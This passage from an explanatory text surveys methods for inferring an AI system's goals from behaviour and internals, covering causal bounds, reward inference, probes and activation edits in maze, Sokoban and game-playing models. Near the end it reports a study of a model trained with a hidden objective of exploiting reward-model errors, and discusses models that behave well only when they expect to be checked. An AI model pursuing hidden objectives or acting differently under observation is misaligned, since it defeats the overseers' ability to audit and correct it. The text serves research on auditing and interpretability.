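If a second drug now puts everyone's blood pressure at level A, nothing changes for the 40% of patients already there. Treatment 1 helps both kinds of patient in this group and treatment 0 helps only one, which gives treatment 1 an advantage of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond at level A, so the AI may believe that all of them would do well with treatment 0 and badly with treatment 1, or the reverse. Its estimate of treatment 1's advantage can therefore be anything from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Because this range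 includes both negative and positive values, the tester can't predict which treatment the AI will think is better.

These limits are exact. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that match every observation, but the AI would choose treatment 1 under the first and treatment 0 under the second. More data of the same kind would not help the tester predict the choice, but data from patients closer to the new situation would. If 90% of patients were already at level A and treatment 1 had an advantage of 0.3 among them (counted as a share of all patients), its advantage in the new situation would be at least 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, and the tester could rule out treatment 0.

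Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the AI's beliefs about the original patients may be wrong by a total variation distance of 0.1 (roughly, 10% of the probability is in the wrong place), the advantage of treatment 1 could be as low as −0.55. If the tester knows only that something about blood pressure will change, the range runs from −1 to 1, so her observations are useless.

This section's problem is closest to the case of an AI that has learned its own idea of health and pursues that instead of the measured result. With no assumption about how the two are related, behaviour again gives no limits. If the AI counts at least 90% of patients with a good measured result as healthy, the advantage of treatment 1 is at least −0.64. To predict a system from its behaviour, a tester therefore has to assume something about its goal, and the accuracy of the prediction depends on that assumption.

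If the goal is known, a tester can instead use behaviour to work out what the system believes, as in Richens and Everitt's guessing game. Richens and colleagues (2025) study how to extract a world model from the behaviour of an agent that pursues whatever goal it is given. For example, suppose a tester tells a mouse-like agent to win a prize, either by ending up in the right-hand square or by drawing a red ball from an urn. She raises the share of red balls until the agent stops moving right and draws from the urn. If it switches at 75%, it acts as if it would reach the right-hand square 75% of the time and slip on the floor otherwise. The inference fails if the agent was pursuing something other than the goal she gave it. A mouse that dislikes the right-hand square would switch earlier and appear to believe that the floor was more slippery.

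### Reporting a set of goals

A tester who knows what a system believes and how it makes mistakes can work out how it ranks and weighs the outcomes it could influence by observing it in enough well-chosen environments. These observations don't show how the system values anything it never controlled, and they can't distinguish between goals that would have led to the same actions in every test. For example, before Langosco and colleagues made the CoinRun wall permeable, "move right" and "reach the wall" were both consistent with the agent's behaviour. Goal-directedness scores don't distinguish between such goals either.

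A report should therefore list every goal that the tests did not rule out, the assumptions behind the list, and the situations in which those goals would lead to different behaviour. For the mouse in the three-room maze, the report might read as follows.

| New situation | What the surviving rewards predict |
|---|---|
| Nest, or an 80% chance of cheese | the gamble, for every surviving reward that isn't constant |
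| Nest, or a 60% chance of cheese | no agreement, because the nest may be worth anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7 |
| A switch that controls the light | no prediction, because the mouse never controlled the light |

The first row is a firm prediction even though the tester doesn't know the exact reward. Similarly, Rolland and colleagues state a condition under which any reward that fits two environments also gives an optimal policy in a third.

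If a language model still repairs a program when the tests would pass whatever it did, that is evidence against passing tests being its only goal. Its goal could still be a working program or a satisfied user. These two goals would lead to different behaviour if the user couldn't tell whether the program worked. A report that named only the best-fitting goal could leave out the one that matters for safety, so the tester should keep a dangerous candidate on the list until an experiment rules it out, even if another fits slightly better.

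## Checking an inferred goal against the network's internals

A game graph describes how a network, or the process that trained it, responds when the consequences of the network's actions change. It does not describe how the network computes its output from its input, which can differ between networks that behave alike.

The mouse on ice is an extreme case. A network trained in that world could consist of a single number, a preference for going right. The discovery algorithms would label getting the cheese as a utility even though nothing in the trained network represents cheese.

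A network whose input shows the cheese has more to represent than one whose input does not. It might locate the cheese, compute which move leads there and take it, or it might store a separate move for every picture in its training data. Checking the inferred goal means looking for an internal state that encodes it, then testing whether changing that state changes the behaviour as the game graph predicts.

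### An editing test

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers called activations. A feature is a pattern in these numbers that represents something, such as the position of the cheese. To test a feature, the experimenter writes down how a network with the inferred goal would respond to a change in the activations, then makes that change while the network runs and compares its moves with the prediction.

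Suppose a network controlling a mouse can observe both the floor type and the cheese, which is on the right. The experimenter finds a feature that seems to represent "the cheese is on the left" and switches it on.

| Edit | Floor keeps most moves | Floor reverses most moves |
|---|---|---|
| None | goes right | goes left |
| The feature means "the cheese is on the left" | goes left | goes right |
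| The feature only triggers a move to the left | goes left | goes left |

On the ordinary floor, the edit has the same effect whether the feature encodes a target or a movement, so only a test on the reversing floor can distinguish the two.

Even a successful edit of this kind changes something closer to a belief than a goal, because it gives the network a false location for the cheese. To edit the goal, the experimenter would have to change how strongly the network seeks cheese. In the maze with cheese, a nest and a bare room, a mouse network with a false belief that the cheese is in the bare room should go there, while one that no longer seeks cheese should go to the nest.

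She also needs a control, because almost any large change to a network's activations can disrupt its behaviour. An edit of the same size in a random direction shows how much of the effect comes from disruption alone.

### Why reading a feature out is not enough

Researchers usually look for features with a probe, a small classifier that they train to predict some fact from a network's activations. A probe can succeed even if the network never uses the fact. Suppose a network is placed in a maze that contains cheese and always moves right, but its first layer passes on the whole picture of the maze. A probe on that layer could locate the cheese almost perfectly, although the cheese has no effect on the network's moves. A powerful probe could also work out facts that the network never computes.

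*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes this problem in GPT-OSS-20B, the model that sometimes picked up a useless key. The researchers trained probes to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its activations just before it began to reason. On 11 × 11 grids, a probe with a hidden layer identified 75.7% of cells correctly, compared with 39.1% for a simpler linear probe. Even on 15 × 15 grids, the probe's top predictions for the positions of the model and the goal were off by less than two steps on average.

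They then checked the model's moves against the reconstructed maps. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map, which suggests that some errors came from an inaccurate internal map and not from a failure to pursue the goal. Overall, though, the moves fit the real grid slightly better, with 86.9% optimal on the real grid and 82.5% on the map, averaged over the five grid sizes. In an open grid, two of the four directions are often equally good, so an inaccurate map can easily make a wrong move look right by chance.

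Finally, they copied activations between runs in which the model or the goal was in different places (activation patching). The model's choices changed only when they patched every layer at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or the token just before the answer. Patching a single layer at the positions where they had decoded the map with probes had no effect. The model may use the grid in its prompt again when it chooses, in which case its choice doesn't depend on the copy of the map at those positions.

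A failed edit doesn't prove that the network doesn't use the information, because other layers may hold copies of it that compensate for the change. The researchers call these experiments preliminary and treat the causal link as an open problem.

### Moving the cheese inside a maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) had more success with one of Langosco and colleagues' maze networks. The network has 3.5 million weights and was trained on mazes where the cheese was always within the top right 5 × 5 squares.

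They first tested its behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner divided, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Using three distances, they could predict whether it would do so with 82.4% accuracy. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which improved the prediction even after they accounted for the number of steps. Only the number of steps would matter to an ideal cheese-seeker, so seeing cheese nearby seems to trigger the pursuit. A single fixed goal, whether cheese or corner, would therefore describe this network badly.

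About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers, called channels. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels by visual inspection whose high values marked the position of the cheese. To check whether the network used them, they replaced the activations in these channels with activations from a different maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the two mazes, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

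The channels therefore affect behaviour largely by encoding the position of the cheese, but 11% is too high for them to encode only that. A second measurement, averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, gave weaker results.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

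The percentages are average changes in the probabilities of the network's moves, and they are probably small because most squares lie in corridors where only one direction makes sense. But even with the cheese in the same place, replacing the cheese channels changed behaviour more than replacing random ones. Mini and colleagues say the results are somewhat weaker than they would expect if the channels encoded only the cheese's position, though they may also have picked channels with unusually large effects of every kind.

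One experiment set a single activation out of 32,768, in one of the cheese channels, to +5.5. The network then often went to the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. This is good evidence that the channel encodes a target and not a movement, since reaching that place takes different moves from different squares.

To measure how well the edits steered the network, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and calculated the average probability per step of taking the direct route there. They used a geometric mean so that short and long routes were comparable. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. If every step of a ten-step route had these probabilities, the network would follow the route without a detour 1.3% or 2.6% of the time, respectively. Control was weaker for squares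 far from the path to the top right corner. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

They also calculated a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector from the activations while the network ran made the network much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. In many mazes, subtracting the vector had the same result as hiding the cheese. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. The vector therefore seems to encode the presence of cheese at a particular location, not a general desire for cheese.

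Adding a similar vector for the top right corner comes closer to editing a goal. It drew the network more strongly to the corner, and Mini and colleagues suggest that it raises the priority of going there. But subtracting the vector didn't weaken the attraction. If one internal quantity set the corner's value, subtraction should have weakened it, unless the quantity was already as low as it could go.

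### Steering a plan in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a network that plays Sokoban well plans internally or relies on complicated rules of thumb. Its designers gave it no explicit model of how the world responds to actions.

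They guessed that a plan would consist of two facts about each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either could also be "never". They trained probes with only 160 parameters each to read these facts from the activations for a single square. As a control, they trained similar probes on the picture of the puzzle. The probes on the activations did far better, so they were not just extracting information that a similar probe could get from the picture.

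The decoded arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The decoded plans became more accurate when Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for the first five steps, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of internal computation. In some puzzles, the network first represented a direct route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one when the direct route was blocked.

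To test whether the plans affected behaviour, they built 200 puzzles with a short and a long route for the player, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The network normally took the short route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route. The controls used patterns from random probes, scaled to a similar size.

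| Layer edited | Player's route: trained probe | Player's route: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits often succeeded too, probably because disrupting the short route is sometimes enough to make the network try the other one. Their success rates had standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points across five random probes. This control makes the 56.2% in the first layer much less impressive. In the third layer, the gap over the random edits is too large to explain this way.

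Bush and colleagues also examined versions of the network saved during the first 50 million steps of training. Versions with more readable plans gained more from extra thinking time. This fits the claim that the network uses the plans, although general improvement during training could have produced both the more readable plans and the larger gains.

After these edits, the network still put the boxes on the targets but took a worse route, as the inferred goal predicts for a player that has ruled out the short one. This supports the claim that the network chooses actions by considering their consequences. The experiment doesn't identify what makes the network pursue the goal of putting boxes on targets, and the network may have no separate feature for that goal, since it was the same in every training puzzle. Bush and colleagues found similar evidence in a different type of network and in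 a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether networks learn to plan in general.

### Editing a model and letting the game continue

In a repeated game, editing one move changes what the other player does next, and both players then read a different history. An experimenter who edits one choice and doesn't continue the game would miss these effects. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) kept an edit in place for a whole game and regenerated every later round.

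Four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights played ten-round games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, against copies of themselves. Without messages, a player changed its move between consecutive rounds 63.8% of the time on average. When the players could first exchange a non-binding one-sentence message, the rate fell to 18.9%.

To find an internal cause, Lorè and colleagues compared activations in two of the models, Qwen and Falcon, after messages that stressed mutual benefit and after messages that put the sender first. The average difference between the two gave a direction, d, in the space of activations. They then removed that direction from the activations h whenever a model chose a move:

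h′ = h − (h · d)d.

For example, if h is (3, 4) and d is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The edit left message writing unchanged, and each edited game was paired with an unedited game that used the same random seed.

Removing the direction had no significant effect up to layer 18 of 28. At layer 20, switching rose by 9.9 percentage points in Qwen and 58.1 in Falcon. At layer 22, Qwen's switching rose from 6% to 70%. This can't be random noise, because a player who chooses independently at random each round switches at most half the time. The edited Qwen also chose each move with little randomness, on average about as much as a player who picks one option 97% of the time. It had gone back to alternating between the two moves, much as it did without messages.

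Lorè and colleagues point out that they compared their direction with random ones when adding it but not when removing it, so removing some other direction might also have increased switching. The two kinds of message also favoured different moves, so the direction may encode a move as much as an attitude.

To check an inferred goal, the experiment would also need a comparison with payoffs. Switching back and forth is not a goal, and in these games it never earned more than cooperating every time. A tester could apply the same method to a feature that seems to encode the payoff for mutual cooperation. Editing that feature should change play over ten rounds in the same way as changing the payoff in the prompt.

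### Classifying networks instead of editing them

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to train a classifier that recognises goal-directed networks in general. They generated some policies at random and others by picking a random reward function and finding a policy that is optimal for it. If the two kinds are equally common and the classifier gives a policy probability p of coming from a reward function, its goal-directedness is

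G = p / (1 − p).

A policy with p = 0.8 scores 4, and one that is as likely to be random as not scores 1. The experiments also used "sparse" reward functions, which are close to zero almost everywhere, because pursuing a distant reward should require more foresight.

In artificial worlds with ten states, the best clue that a policy was optimal for some reward was how rarely it stayed in the same state. Such policies also tended to move to states with more exits. In a larger taxi-driving game, Xu and Rivera trained 50 policies on sparse rewards and 50 on dense ones, and their classifiers learned to tell them apart. They then changed 70 to 80 of the 500 actions in policies trained on the game's normal reward, so that the taxi got stuck in loops and stopped reaching its destination. The classifiers rated these broken policies about as goal-directed as the originals, so a high rating is poor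 evidence that a policy has a goal.

For language models, they used activations instead of policies. They fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems, computing the training error from either one random token in each text or all of them, reasoning that the one-token version resembles a sparse reward. A classifier trained on these copies' activations also correctly ranked copies trained on a different set of maths problems, placing those trained on ten tokens between the one-token and all-token copies. The classifier clearly detected a difference in training, but nobody had shown that the one-token models pursued any goal more than the others did, so it may have detected nothing else.

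Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and tested whether a classifier could tell from a network's weights which task it was trained on, but the classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that goals have no distinctive signature inside a network, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. But their result shows only that these classifiers couldn't find a signature in raw weights that held across separately trained networks. Mini and colleagues didn't need such a signature, since they searched a single network and checked what they found by editing it.

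### A model with a known hidden objective

In most of these experiments, nobody knows the network's goal for certain, so nobody can check whether the inferred goal is correct. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* by deliberately training an objective into a language model. They taught the model about errors in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others that its training had not rewarded, which is consistent with it having learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models rather than a set of separate habits.

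Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using methods that included searching the training data, provoking revealing behaviour and examining internal features. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, without access to its weights or training data, and did not find it. This access seems to matter, but with only four teams and several methods, the result doesn't show how much examining internal features contributed. An objective that developers plant with purpose-made documents may be easier to find than one that emerges by accident. *AuditBench* (2026) also tests auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours.

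### A useful description or an internal cause

The standard for success in these tests depends on what a goal is. On Dennett's view, a system has a goal if attributing one helps predict what it does, however it works inside. Rajcic and Søgaard contrast this with accounts in the philosophy of action that treat beliefs and desires as internal states that cause actions. A network that stores an answer for every picture and one that locates the cheese have the same goal on Dennett's view if they behave alike, but on the causal accounts a network has the goal only if it has a suitable internal state.

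Rajcic and Søgaard argue that a goal may not lie entirely inside the system. They imagine a mouse that learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. If cheese is the only yellow thing in its world, "it wants cheese" predicts its behaviour perfectly, but an experimenter looking for a cheese feature would find only a yellow one. They also cite a study of mice whose brain cells tracked progress through a task without needing an explicit representation of the goal. Failing to find an internal goal is therefore weak evidence against goal-directed behaviour.

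The two views make different predictions outside the tested situations. A mouse that seeks yellow would run to a lemon, but the description "it wants cheese" doesn't predict this. An experimenter could put a lemon in the maze, but she might not think to do so until she found the yellow feature.

The maze and Sokoban results favour the causal view for those networks, since researchers changed specific internal states and the networks' behaviour changed largely as predicted. They also show why the goals attributed to a network are partly a matter of description. The maze network's pursuit of cheese depends on several overlapping mechanisms and on how near the cheese looks, and no single place in the network held a goal that Mini and colleagues could strengthen or weaken. For GPT-OSS-20B, the behavioural description is currently better supported than any internal one, because no one has shown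 that the map the probes could read controls the moves.

For safety, the causal view matters most when a system has a reason to behave well during testing. A model whose goal is to help and a model that helps only while it expects to be checked could give identical answers in every test. Describing both as helpful would be accurate until the checks stopped. To tell them apart using their internals, a tester would need to find the feature that represents being checked, switch it off and see whether the model still helps. A random edit of the same size would serve as a control.
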